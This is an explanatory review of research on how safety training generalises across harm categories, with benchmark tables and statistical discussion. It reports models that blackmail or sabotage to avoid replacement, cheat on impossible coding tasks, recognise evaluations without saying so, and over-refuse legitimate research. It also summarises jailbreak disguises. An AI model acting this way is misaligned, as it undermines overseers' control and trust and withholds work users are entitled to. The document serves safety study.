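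Next, they collected new answers to scenarios of this kind, adding an instruction that encouraged the model to consider its values. They removed the instruction before training, so the model trained only on the scenarios and answers. These answers discussed the ethics of the situation more often, instead of simply passing up the chance to misbehave.

The last dataset leaves out the test-like scenarios. Instead, a user facing an ethical dilemma asks for advice, and the model gives a careful answer. The model never has to act and has no stake in the outcome.

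| Training data | Size in tokens (pieces of text) | Misbehaviour on the three tests |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios, good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Test-like scenarios, good behaviour with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more data | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice dataset produced test results as good as those from a dataset about 28 times larger that looked much more like the tests. It also did better on a separate automated assessment covering a wider range of misbehaviour. Training on the test-like scenarios had lowered the measured rate of blackmail and sabotage without improving the results of that assessment, so a developer who looked only at the first set of tests would have thought the problem nearly solved.

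The difference between 15% and 3% may not be due only to the added deliberation. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter summary, describes the second method as rewriting the responses to add deliberation. According to the longer account, the team sampled new responses, which may have differed in other ways too. The amount of data is unlikely to explain the difference, since the results were similar when every dataset had 8,000 transcripts.

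The advice format was not enough by itself either. In the final step of making that dataset, Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should behave. Without this step, misbehaviour was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training. Most of the benefit therefore came from the quality of the answers. The rewriting could have changed the advice as well as the reasons for it, so even this result does not isolate the effect of reasons.

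Two other experiments used no examples of the desired behaviour in the test situation. In one, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. In the other, adding descriptions of software tools to ordinary harmful chats helped slightly, although the model never needed the tools. This fits Zong and colleagues' earlier finding that safety training can fail when the format changes.

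### Explaining the rules before showing examples

Li and colleagues applied their method to a similar test, in which a company's email agent discovers that it may be replaced and could prevent this by causing harm. They trained two Qwen models first on documents explaining a set of principles, then on ordinary conversations that followed those principles. Misbehaviour fell from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. Fine-tuning on conversations with written reasoning, but without the documents, reduced it to 48% and 14%.

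The principles discussed fear of termination and explained why it can distort judgement, so this training covered the same subject as the test, though in a different format. The result therefore does not show that good reasons about one subject carry over to another. The advantage also shrank as the team added fine-tuning examples, and with as many as 80,000, Qwen3-32B did about as well with written reasoning alone.

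They also compared explanations with extra rules by expanding five rules into two versions of the same length, one that explained the values behind each rule and one that added more detailed rules. Both reduced misbehaviour, but explanations were better at preventing the model from reinterpreting its safety rules to justify something harmful. In Qwen2.5-32B, the rate of this mistake fell from 20% to 2% with explanations and to 12% with extra rules. Reasons may therefore help a model apply a rule properly.

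### Rewarding good behaviour in health conversations

In June 2026, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI published a different approach in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They wrote realistic conversations to test 15 traits, such as truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about serious risks, across 12 domains, including health, law and engineering. Each conversation had its own criteria for a good answer, which the team used as the reward.

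These conversations made up 5% of the model's reinforcement learning data, and the other 95% was OpenAI's standard mixture. The baseline started from the same model and used the same amount of computing, but trained only on the standard mixture. The new model scored higher than the baseline on 44 of 53 outside benchmarks (83%) of safety, honesty and health advice, and its average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. After correction for the number of tests, 30 improvements and three declines were statistically significant.

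In a narrower version, the 5% contained only health conversations. This model beat the baseline on 17 of 19 benchmarks unrelated to health, and 14 of those gains were significant. The average gain was 11.3 points, though one benchmark declined significantly. On impossible programming tasks that tempt a model to cheat, its score for not cheating rose from 14% to 40%. A third version, trained without health or science conversations, still improved on tests of health advice.

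OpenAI also trained a model on the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and following instructions. That model did not improve significantly on any of ten representative tests, whereas the model rewarded for the traits improved on seven. Because OpenAI rewarded traits rather than explanations, the experiment does not directly test training on reasons, but it does show that what training rewards in an answer can matter more than which topics the data cover.

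### Conduct is not a harm category

None of these experiments measured transfer between harm categories such as fraud and self-harm. The health-only version left out whole domains, but it may still have included the trait that the tests measured. For example, a model that learns to admit uncertainty about a medicine has practised honesty, which a test for deception in programming also measures. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge this overlap and regard it as part of their hypothesis that a few broad traits underlie many kinds of good behaviour. If that is right, harm categories might also improve together, but testing this would require measuring each category separately.

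The blackmail tests may also be an especially favourable case for training on reasons. In a typical answer that Kutasov and colleagues reproduce, the model writes that its plan "could be considered blackmail" and then concludes that the stakes justify it. The model identifies the harm and acts anyway, which better ethical reasoning could plausibly fix. Such reasoning might help much less with a request whose harm the model does not recognize, such as the one about the lost job and the bridges.

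### Refusing without an apology

In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) studied harmful requests directly. A typical safety answer combines a stock refusal ("I'm sorry, but I can't help with that") with a reason (counterfeiting is illegal and carries severe penalties). They made versions of the same training answers with the refusal only, the reason only, or both. They fine-tuned four pretrained models on 256 of these answers plus 1,024 ordinary examples, and repeated the experiment with up to 2,048 safety answers. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B.

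| Training answers contain | Harmless *XSTest* questions answered, 256 examples | The same, 2,048 examples | Harmful requests answered, 256 examples | The same, 2,048 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal only | 48% | 16% | 2% | 0% |
| Refusal and reason | 39% | 35% | 2% | 1% |
| Reason only | 71% | 70% | 6% | 0% |

Training on more bare refusals made the model much more likely to refuse harmless questions, while training on more reasons alone hardly changed how often it refused them. The models trained only on reasons still turned down most harmful requests from the MaliciousInstruct benchmark by describing the danger instead of giving instructions, though slightly less reliably in some cases. Mistral 7B, for example, answered 12% of these requests after training on 512 reasons, compared with 2–3% for the other two versions.

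Specific reasons worked better than generic ones. Llama answered 80% of the harmless questions when each reason named the requested action, and 66% when it referred only to "this kind of behavior" or something similar. But harmful answers were a little more common with specific reasons, at 5% compared with 2%.

When Kim and Kim put "Thank you for asking!" in front of every reason, the model answered 44% of the harmless questions, only slightly more than with an apology, so the wording of the refusal was not the main problem. If every safety answer opens with the same words, the model may learn mainly when to produce that opening, and an alarming word in the request is an easy signal to use.

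In another experiment that supports this, Kim and Kim added refusals only to training answers for requests containing a particular word, such as "steal". The model then answered 52% of harmless questions containing "steal", down from 64% with no refusals in the training data. Across five such words, the average drop was about 14 percentage points, though the figures for individual words are rough because each had only 50 questions. The model also became more likely to refuse questions containing one of the words, "money", when the added refusals were attached to other words.

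These results are good evidence that the form of an answer affects what a model learns from it. However, they mostly concern overgeneralization, and Kim and Kim did not hold any category of harm out of training. On four harder safety benchmarks, Llama gave harmful answers to 20% of prompts when trained on reasons only and 21% when trained on both reasons and refusals, so removing the refusals made little difference.

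### Reasoning through guidelines

Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025; not the STAR-1 team), in *Leveraging Reasoning with Guidelines to Elicit and Utilize Knowledge*, had GPT-4o answer harmful requests under written guidelines that required it to work in steps, reflect on each step, score its safety from 0 to 1, and take the scores into account in the final answer. They kept only answers that followed the guidelines and ended in a refusal. They then removed the guidelines from the prompts and trained Llama 3.1 8B on the remaining prompts and answers, so that it would reason this way without them.

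For comparison, they trained another copy on direct refusals to the same pool of 5,000 harmful requests. Both copies also trained on 30,000 helpful examples. The table shows how often each gave a harmful answer.

| Form of the harmful request | Trained on refusals | Trained on guided reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 3.5% | 0% |
| Published jailbreak prompts | 45.5% | 4% |
| Written in a cipher | 58% | 0% |
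| Moved into the past tense | 50% | 17% |
| Framed persuasively | 92% | 44% |

Guided reasoning carried over much better to disguised requests, although it still failed on nearly half of the persuasive ones. The model could also use guidelines added at test time. Under an automated attack called PAIR, which often invents roles or fictional settings, it gave harmful answers 68% of the time. Adding a guideline about such settings reduced this to 14%, while the model trained on refusals stayed at 96%. In principle, a developer could use the same approach for a harm missing from the training data, but the team tested it only on new disguises.

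They argue that refusal training fails to draw on knowledge the model already has. Their evidence is that the refusal-trained model did much better when they sampled 64 answers to each request and counted only the best. This is a weak test, because a model that randomly gave harmful answers 90% of the time would still produce at least one safe answer in 64 attempts 99.9% of the time.

### What reasoning costs

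STAR-1 and SafePath made reasoning models refuse more than a third of harmless *XSTest* questions, so written reasoning does not reliably prevent over-refusal. In a more controlled comparison, *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) trained three pretrained models of 8 or 9 billion parameters on 16,000 harmless and 4,000 safety-related prompts, with or without written reasoning. It also used ORPO, a preference method related to DPO. ORPO learns from pairs of answers, so it needed a somewhat different dataset. The table averages the results over the three models.

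| Training | Harmful answers on StrongREJECT | Harmful answers on WildJailbreak | Harmless *XSTest* questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57% | 55% | 8% |
| Answers only | 24% | 42% | 53% |
| Answers with reasoning | 6% | 40% | 23% |
| ORPO | 2% | 15% | 33% |

Training on reasons reduced both kinds of mistake compared with training on answers alone. But it made almost no difference on WildJailbreak, whose harmful prompts use more varied disguises. ORPO was much safer on that benchmark. Training on preferences between good and bad answers may teach a model something that training on reasons does not. The team did not try combining the two.

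Training with reasoning lowered general ability. On 200 questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, Gemma 2 scored 40–44% after training with reasoning and 53–55% after training on answers alone. The gap for Llama 3.1 was only four points, which could be chance with so few questions. Models that write out their reasoning also take longer to answer.

Other teams found little or no such drawback. Wang and colleagues report that guided reasoning raised their 8-billion-parameter model's average score on programming, maths and tool use from 49% to 51%, but they did not test for over-refusal. Jagadeesh and colleagues found no decline on tests of science, maths, programming or following instructions.

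The refusal rate of OpenAI's model rose from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday chats and from 13% to 24% on the alignment tests. Some of the refusals on the tests are probably appropriate, since many of those tests involve unsafe requests. When the team compared only the cases where neither model refused, the new model still did better on 19 of 20 benchmarks, so refusals cannot explain most of the improvement.

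### Could the models be recognising the tests?

A model that can tell when it is being tested might behave well in tests and worse elsewhere. *Thoughts On Evaluation Awareness in Claude Opus 4.5* (2025) points out that Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5, but not Opus 4.5, on scenarios resembling its blackmail tests. Both models still mentioned being in a test at similar rates, so avoiding test-like training data evidently does not stop models from recognizing tests.

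Counting how often a model's output mentions being tested probably underestimates how often the model treats a situation as a test. Researchers writing in the Transformer Circuits Thread trained a system to translate a model's activations into text. When they used it to audit Claude Opus 4.6, they found cases in which the activations indicated that the model was treating the situation as a test, but its output did not mention this.

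Two studies partly address the concern that models improve because they recognise tests. Kutasov and colleagues used models whose pretraining ended before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so it was not in their pretraining data, but the models could still have recognised the situation as artificial. Jagadeesh and colleagues have better evidence, because 16 of their 53 benchmarks use data from real conversations. The new model improved on 14 of these, so test recognition is unlikely to explain all of the improvement. But the average gain on the 16 was only 3.6 points, compared with about 11 on the other 37. Test recognition could account for some of that difference, or the benchmarks based on real data may leave less room for improvement.

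### Stated and implied harm

Wu, Quan and colleagues (2025), in *Read the Scene, Not the Script*, nearly test whether reasons help a model look past a request's wording. They argue that models attend too much to how a request sounds and too little to what would happen if they answered it. They built 4,000 training examples in which the model reasons about consequences, and compared them with examples that used the same pool of prompts but had ordinary safety reasoning or none. The disguised requests in the table are harmful requests reworded to be persuasive.

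| Training | Qwen2.5 7B: answered disguised requests | Qwen2.5 7B: answered harmless *XSTest* questions | Mistral 7B: answered disguised requests | Mistral 7B: answered harmless *XSTest* questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 66% | 93% | 71% |
| No reasoning | 37% | 69% | 31% | 42% |
| Safety reasoning | 42% | 68% | 26% | 62% |
| Reasoning about consequences | 35% | 71% | 23% | 68% |

Safety training of any kind produced most of the improvement on disguised requests. Training with reasoning about consequences added two points for Qwen, well within the margin of error, and eight for Mistral. Its clearest benefit was that Mistral answered harmless questions far more often. However, on the mostly direct requests in *SORRY-Bench*, Mistral gave harmful answers 16% of the time after training with reasoning, compared with 7% after training without it. The gap between direct and disguised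 requests can therefore narrow partly because a model handles direct requests worse.

The best evidence on harm that a model must infer is still the experiment by Fu and colleagues, who found the gap in both reasoning and non-reasoning models. In their small reasoning model, SafePath narrowed the gap from 38 percentage points to 18. STAR-1, whose training examples include written reasoning, made the model safer on both kinds of aim but widened the gap to 45 points.

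One method has narrowed the gap in one small model, but the experiment does not show that reasons were responsible, because Fu and colleagues did not train a version on the same requests with plain refusals. A direct test would be to train one copy of a model on refusals and another on reasons, then give both copies requests that state a harm and requests that only imply the same harm. Karne's requests would suit this well, since each comes in a blunt, a direct and an indirect version.

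## How released models behave in each harm category

Released models usually refuse requests involving violent or sexual crimes, but often comply with unsafe requests for medical, legal or financial advice. Models also differ widely within a single category. On one set of biology prompts, refusal rates across 19 models ranged from under 1% to about 95%.

These results are harder to explain than those of a training experiment. A released model's behavior depends on its developer's data, training methods and policies, and outsiders usually know little about any of them. A low score might come from scarce training data, a failure to recognize the harm or respond to it, a deliberate policy or a poor test. Comparing two versions of a model, or two models from the same company, can rule out some of these explanations.

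### Sixteen models on 14 kinds of harm

Li and colleagues took 132 of their 200 prompts from *SORRY-Bench* and the other 68 from a public collection of real chatbot conversations. They sorted the prompts into the 14 categories and kept only those labelled unsafe, which left an average of 14 per category. The models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.20, all of which now have successors. GPT-5.5 judged the 3,200 responses. On a sample of 100, it agreed with human annotators 95% of the time about whether the model had complied.

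Overall, the models did not do what the user asked in 77% of cases. They complied fully in 17% and partly in 4%, and a safety filter blocked most of the rest. Non-compliance was 95% for violent crimes and 92% for sex-related crimes, but 47% for specialised advice. Compliance also varied by model. Llama 3.1 8B complied with 8% of the prompts, while Qwen3-32B complied with 38% when it reasoned before answering.

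Non-compliance is a broader measure than refusal because it includes any response that doesn't deliver what the user asked for, even if it offers something else useful. About 39% of the non-compliant responses gave the user real help of a safer kind, so models get credit for safe completions as well as refusals. However, a careful answer to a medical question and a reckless one both count as compliance. This matters a great deal for specialised advice and hardly at all for violent crime.

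A model can also have a high rate of non-compliance and still treat a suicidal user badly. In the suicide and self-harm category, the models showed more empathy than in any other, but around 40% of their refusals described the user's request as wrong. Li and colleagues point out that clinical guidance recommends a non-judgemental attitude, and that people with suicidal thoughts may already feel ashamed.

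The reasons models give for refusing do little to explain the differences between categories. About 70% of refusals appealed to ethics or the law, and only 6% mentioned the developer's rules. But a model can cite ethics when the developer's policy led it to refuse, so these figures don't show how often policy was the cause.

### Advice that companies want their models to give

Developer policy probably explains much of the low figure for specialised advice. OpenAI publishes scores for how well its models answer health questions, which would make little sense if it wanted them to refuse. It also tests accuracy on medical, legal and financial questions. According to a Chinese news report, 华尔街见闻's *GPT-6今起免费用，拒答变少，话变多了*, OpenAI found that its October 2026 versions of GPT-6 beat their predecessors on nearly all of its accuracy measures, including the medical, legal and financial ones.

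However, a permissive policy may not fully explain the low refusal rate for professional advice. Li and colleagues kept only prompts labelled unsafe, so developers presumably would not want their models to comply with all of them. Professional advice was also among the weakest categories for the models that Kumar and colleagues trained on very few examples of it, though no company had trained those models to give advice freely. Either a shortage of examples or a permissive policy would produce a low refusal rate, and a commercial model could easily have both.

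The low non-compliance rate of 47% could reflect a sensible policy that the models learned well, or a failure of safety training. Having doctors and lawyers grade the compliant answers would help to separate the two. The rate would look like sensible policy if most of the answers were careful and suitably qualified, and more like a failure if many were dangerous.

The AIR-Bench 2024 benchmark drew its 314 risk categories from government regulations and AI companies' own policies. But policies change, and they can differ between users of the same product. Chen (2026) reported in *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms* that new restrictions on ChatGPT would apply even when a teenager's question "appears harmless". Under that policy, refusing a 15-year-old's harmless question about guns is correct behaviour, but the usual tests for over-refusal would count it as a mistake.

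### Two categories that improved in seven weeks

Developers often release a model with a system card, a report on its abilities and risks. OpenAI's cards include safety scores by category. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI builds the main tests from difficult conversations like those real users have, concentrating on cases where its existing models did not yet respond well. The score is the share of responses that comply with OpenAI's safety policies. OpenAI runs the tests without the separate filters that protect its products, so the scores describe the model itself.

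This way of choosing prompts makes comparisons between categories risky. A score of 70% for harassment and 90% for personal data might only mean that OpenAI found harder conversations about harassment. Comparing two versions of a model on the same test is more informative.

The clearest example involves an older model. OpenAI's October 2025 addendum to the GPT-5 system card covers sensitive conversations and compares the model's August 15 and October 3 versions. The table gives safety scores in 12 categories, including "emotional reliance", which concerns users who come to depend on the chatbot emotionally.

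| Category | August version | October version |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 27.3% | 92.6% |
| Emotional reliance | 50.7% | 97.6% |
| Threatening harassment | 65.3% | 70.6% |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 72.0% | 80.0% |
| Threatening hate | 78.0% | 79.1% |
| Violent wrongdoing | 78.2% | 83.4% |
| Sexual exploitation | 78.5% | 91.0% |
| Non-violent hate | 80.0% | 85.3% |
| Self-harm, signs of intent | 87.4% | 93.3% |
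| Personal data | 87.6% | 90.8% |
| Sexual content involving minors | 90.6% | 95.9% |
| Extremism | 93.3% | 92.5% |

Scores rose by 65 percentage points for mental health and 47 for emotional reliance. Scores in the other ten categories rose by only five points on average, so a general improvement in safety can't explain the two large gains. OpenAI had been working on these two kinds of conversation.

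The low August scores most likely arose because GPT-5 had too little training on how to respond, and its training on other harms had not made up for this. They probably did not reflect a deliberate policy, since OpenAI treated them as a problem and fixed it. GPT-5 also seems to have already been able to recognise the harm, because seven weeks is a short time to teach a model much about mental illness. This is close to a direct test of a data shortage, but not a clean one, because OpenAI may have changed more than the training data, and it both wrote the tests and did the training.

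The evidence that the new training helped in the ten other categories is weaker. Their scores rose slightly, but might have done so anyway over seven weeks of ordinary development.

### The same company, two different models

A month later, OpenAI published scores for GPT-5.1, which came in a "thinking" version that reasons at length before answering and an "instant" version that responds quickly. The card also includes scores for the earlier versions. The table shows seven of the card's 13 categories.

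| Category | GPT-5 thinking | GPT-5.1 thinking | GPT-5 instant, October | GPT-5.1 instant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 46.6% | 68.4% | 94.4% | 88.3% |
| Emotional reliance | 81.2% | 78.5% | 98.6% | 94.5% |
| Harassment | 81.5% | 74.7% | 74.5% | 83.6% |
| Hate | 88.3% | 83.9% | 80.6% | 89.7% |
| Self-harm, signs of intent | 95.9% | 95.8% | 89.3% | 90.9% |
| Personal data | 96.6% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
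| Extremism | 100% | 100% | 97.8% | 98.9% |

GPT-5.1 thinking's scores range from 68% for mental health to 100% for personal data and extremism. Some of that range must come from differences in test difficulty, but that is unlikely to fully explain the low mental health score, because GPT-5.1 instant scored 20 points higher on the same test. A difference in policy is also an unlikely explanation, because OpenAI has no obvious reason to want the thinking model to respond worse to people in distress.

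The instant model seems to have received the targeted training first. Its mental health score on this version of the test rose from 25% to 94% between August and October 2025. Only that model improved during this period, and the thinking model was still catching up in November. Reasoning did not make up for the missing training, although the thinking models recognised signs of self-harm better than the instant ones.

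Progress in one category can also come with losses in another. GPT-5.1 thinking gained 22 points on mental health over its predecessor but lost seven on harassment and four on hate. The smaller changes could be noise. The tests were also still changing. OpenAI had warned that these tests were new and might evolve, and what appears to be the same August version of GPT-5 scored 51% on emotional reliance in the October table and 69% in the November one.

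By September 2026, OpenAI had reported that GPT-6 Astra matched or beat its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on all of the company's safety tests. More unusually, it reported gains on conversations in which no single message reveals a harmful aim, so the model has to infer it from the whole exchange. Earlier models did badly on similar tests, and the improvement suggests that developers can make progress on implied harm when they work on it. But these conversations concern self-harm and violence. In Karne's experiment, Gemma answered implied requests about fraud more often than those in any other category, and a model could get much better at spotting suicidal users without getting any better at spotting fraud.

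### Stricter standards for teenagers

A model's score in a category also depends on who the user is. OpenAI sets stricter limits for users under 18 on sexual content, emotional reliance, eating disorders and access to age-restricted goods. For example, the model may engage in romantic role-play with an adult but should refuse if it thinks the user is a teenager. It therefore has to recognise the kind of request and apply the rule for the user's age.

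In August 2026, OpenAI began publishing separate scores for users under 18. The next month it reported that GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six categories it tests. Scores improved most for eating disorders and for age-restricted goods and dangerous activities. OpenAI had built the rules for teenagers into Astra's post-training, which probably explains at least part of the improvement.

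The gains did not extend to every model in the family. In October, OpenAI replaced GPT-5.6 Luna, the model that free users get, with GPT-6 Luna. The system card for that update, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), gives the scores. 华尔街见闻 reported that the under-18 score for emotional reliance fell from 92.7% to 73.4%, so the failure rate on these difficult conversations rose from about 7% to 27%. It also reported declines on self-harm, gore and sexual content.

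A policy change doesn't explain the lower score well, since emotional reliance is one of the areas where OpenAI says it wants to be stricter with teenagers. The Luna models, OpenAI's fastest and cheapest, might be worse at noticing a teenager's growing attachment, but model size can't be the whole explanation because the previous Luna scored almost 93%.

The new training may have weakened behaviour that the old model had learned. GPT-6 Luna also writes much longer answers than its predecessor, with the average on one health test rising from 2,920 to 5,289 characters. Writing more might make a chatbot less likely to maintain emotional distance from a lonely teenager, but that is a guess. The drop does show that a high score in one generation doesn't guarantee a high score in the next, even when the developer has a policy on the category and measures it.

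Outside testers have been more critical than OpenAI's own scores would suggest. *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported that Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that reviews media for children, found failures in five key areas. The report came out on the day GPT-6 Luna started to reach free users, so most of the testing must have involved earlier models. Common Sense Media and OpenAI may also disagree about what a chatbot should do for a teenager, in which case a model could follow OpenAI's rules and still fail the outside test.

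### A gap inside a category

A model can also be safe across most of a category but fail on one small part of it. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a case that OpenAI fixed before release. SecureBio, which tests AI models for biological risks, received early access to GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26, 2026. It tested several versions, including one without the separate classifiers that normally block dangerous biology requests. Removing the classifiers shows how the model behaves on its own.

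This version refused only 2.1% of requests on one narrow benchmark of biological misuse. Earlier OpenAI models that SecureBio tested the same way, such as GPT-6 Astra, refused every request.

SecureBio reported its preliminary findings on October 30. A week later, OpenAI supplied an updated version, which refused every request even without the classifiers. The versions with full production safeguards had already been refusing every request, so the public was never exposed to the gap. SecureBio still thinks it is important that the model itself refuses, because attackers might get past the classifiers and OpenAI can turn them off for trusted users.

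Several of the usual explanations don't fit here. A faulty benchmark would not produce 100% for the earlier models, 2% for one version and 100% for the next. OpenAI evidently didn't intend the behaviour, because the company changed it within days. The model also probably didn't lack knowledge, since it scored far above the typical human expert on most of SecureBio's biology tests.

In some cases the model replaced the hazardous part of the request with something harmless and then kept helping, which is some direct evidence that it recognised the danger. This looks a lot like a failed safe completion. A model trained to help as far as it safely can might treat the rest of the task as acceptable once the harmless substitute was in place. SecureBio disagreed, because a user could apply the same help to the hazardous original. If this interpretation is right, the model misjudged which parts of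 the answer were dangerous, and applied a lesson from training that works well for most requests but not for this one. SecureBio saw this behaviour in only some cases, though, so the substitution can't explain all of the missing refusals.

An ordinary category score could easily have missed the problem. Suppose a developer tests biological safety with 500 prompts, ten of which resemble the ones in SecureBio's benchmark. If the model went from refusing all ten to refusing none, the category score would fall by two percentage points, which most readers of a system card would attribute to chance.

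OpenAI's quick repair is encouraging, but it is unclear what the company repaired. SecureBio describes the versions it tested as the same underlying model with different safeguards, so the update may have changed the model's instructions or some other safeguard without any new training on the missing requests.

### Nineteen models and the same biology prompts

Models from different companies differ in their responses to biology requests much more than their overall safety scores suggest. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) contains 47 sets of three prompts about protein design, a common task in drug research. The prompts in each set use nearly the same wording to request the same kind of work on different proteins. The first is a human protein with no known security concerns, the second comes from a dangerous germ such as the one that causes tuberculosis, and the third is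 a toxin or comes from an organism under the tightest controls. A model therefore has to judge the risk from the protein itself.

The researchers gave the 141 prompts to 19 models in May 2026, five times each, and three other models judged the answers. They also wrote 15 openly harmful prompts that any well-trained model should refuse. The table shows the models at the two extremes.

| Model | Refused the 141 research prompts | Refused the 15 openly harmful prompts |
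|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 94.9% | 100% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 0.6% | 9.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.6% | 1.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.6% | 1.3% |

Kimi must have refused a lot of legitimate research. It refused 94.9% of all prompts, and a third of the prompts concern ordinary human proteins. Even if it refused all the rest, it must also have refused about 85% of these harmless ones. The other three models failed in the opposite way, helping with nearly everything, including requests that openly aimed at harm.

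A permissive policy on research could explain a low refusal rate in the first column, but not in the second, unless the developer has no objection to openly harmful biology requests. Policy also can't easily explain differences between models from the same company. GPT-5.5 refused all of the openly harmful prompts, while the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini refused 11%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 96%, and its lighter Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite refused 45%. The smaller models may have had less safety training on biology, or may know too little about it to recognize what the request is for. Their developers may also have decided that a weak model's help is not dangerous enough to be worth refusing. These figures don't show which of these explanations apply.

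Results from the Llama models suggest that general safety training can fail to cover biology. Llama 3.1 8B complied with fewer harmful requests than any other model in the study by Li and colleagues. But Llama 3.3 70B, a later and larger model in the same family, refused only one of 75 attempts at the openly harmful biology prompts. The comparison is loose because the models differ, but the results are what one would expect if Meta's safety training covered everyday harms much better than technical ones.

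### Refusals that come from outside the model

After allowing for the type of task and the level of risk, Weidener and colleagues estimate that the odds of a refusal were about 21 times higher for Anthropic's four models than for the others (the more cautious of their two calculations gives an uncertainty range of 6 to 78). They found no clear difference between American and Asian developers.

Much of the high refusal rate in biology may come from content filters rather than from what the models learned. Every time Anthropic's models refused one of the 15 openly harmful prompts, a content filter had blocked it. On the main prompts, the judges classified 99.8% of these models' refusals as based on safety policy. In the study by Li and colleagues, by contrast, Claude Opus 4.6 gave an ethical reason for 92% of its refusals. Both studies tested that model, so the uniform refusals in biology probably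 come from a filter that Anthropic places around its models. Weidener and colleagues similarly attribute the effect to how users access the models. A high refusal rate in biology is therefore poor evidence that safety training generalized well to it. OpenAI's category scores leave out such filters, so they measure something different from these refusal rates.

A simple refusal rate also fails to show whether a model refuses the right things. Weidener and colleagues use a measure called Youden's J:

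J = refusal rate on the riskiest proteins − refusal rate on the harmless ones

A model that refuses every prompt or none scores 0, and one that perfectly separates harmful prompts from harmless ones scores 1. Grok 4.20 had the highest score, 0.787, although it ranked seventh for refusals overall. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions of Opus but was no better at refusing the riskiest prompts. This most likely means that it refused more of the harmless ones.

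One weakness of this measure is that it counts refusing prompts about the riskiest proteins as a success, even though those prompts still describe legitimate research. For example, designing a molecule that binds to a toxin could be the first step towards a treatment, and some biologists would call refusing to help over-refusal. Half of the 18 leading models in the study often gave partial help with warnings on these prompts. Such an answer could be a good safe completion or could reveal dangerous information, depending on what the model left out.

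Small changes to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before the user's message, also had large effects on some models. Weidener and colleagues repeated part of the test on five models with four versions of the prompt. The refusal rates of the two Anthropic models changed by at most seven percentage points, as one would expect if a separate filter made most of the decisions. The rates of the other three changed by 27 to 87 points, so for those models a few words of instruction could matter as much as the choice of developer.

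## How far category scores can be trusted

Category scores can reveal a weakness that an overall average hides, but they are easy to over-interpret. Many are based on only a few prompts, and the judge that grades the answers may be worse at spotting some harms than others. A refusal rate can also count a good answer as a failure.

### What an average hides

Suppose a model gives safe answers to 99% of prompts in nine categories and 50% in the tenth. Its average score is

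(9 × 99 + 50) / 10 = 94.1%

A second model that scores 94.1% in every category has the same average. To compare other ways of summarising the results, suppose that the tenth category is self-harm, that it makes up 1% of users' requests, and that a failure in it is ten times as bad as a failure in any other category.

| Summary | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 94.1% | 94.1% |
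| Mean weighted by usage | 98.5% | 94.1% |
| Mean weighted by severity | 73.2% | 94.1% |
| Worst category | 50% | 94.1% |

Weighting by usage favours the first model, because few users raise the subject it handles badly, while weighting by severity favours the second. A developer estimating total harm should multiply the two weights, which gives the first model a score of 94.5% and makes the two models about equally safe. But that result depends heavily on a guess about how severe a self-harm failure is. If it is 20 times as bad as the other failures, the second model is clearly safer.

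Reporting the lowest category score doesn't require weighting the categories, but that score is sensitive to chance. If a model's true score is 95% in all ten categories and each is tested with 20 prompts, there is about a 54% chance that at least one category will score 85% or lower.

Gaps this large occur in practice. *Automated Safety Evaluations Across 20 Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models averaged 95.7% on misinformation but only 24.3% on privacy and impersonation. A buyer could not infer that gap from the best model's overall score of 86.2%. Khan and Hadfield-Menell found that privacy rankings depend heavily on the benchmark, which is a reason not to take the 24.3% too literally.

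### How many prompts a category needs

A model that fails one prompt in ten has a measured failure rate of 10%, but its true rate could be much lower or higher. A common way to calculate the plausible range is the Wilson interval:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the measured failure rate, n is the number of prompts, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The table shows how the interval narrows as n grows.

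| Failures | Prompts | Measured rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10% | 2–40% |
| 10 | 100 | 10% | 6–17% |
| 100 | 1,000 | 10% | 8–12% |

Ten prompts are usually enough to detect a very high failure rate in a category, because a model that fails half the time has only about a 1% chance of failing fewer than two of them. They are too few to show that a category is safe, since even with no failures, the 95% Wilson interval for the failure rate is 0–28%.

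Showing that a category's failure rate is low can take hundreds of prompts. If the true rate is 1%, the chance of seeing no failures in n prompts is 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5% at n = 299. A developer who wants 95% confidence that the rate is below 1% therefore needs about 300 prompts with no failures, or about 470 with one. For the 44 topics in *SORRY-Bench*, 300 prompts each would mean 13,200 prompts, 30 times as many as the benchmark has.

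Repeating the same prompts measures the model's behaviour on those prompts more precisely, but it can't replace testing a wider range of prompts. Ten prompts run 30 times each produce 300 answers, yet if the model handles one of those prompts badly, it will probably do so most of the time. The 300 answers therefore provide little information about the rest of the category.

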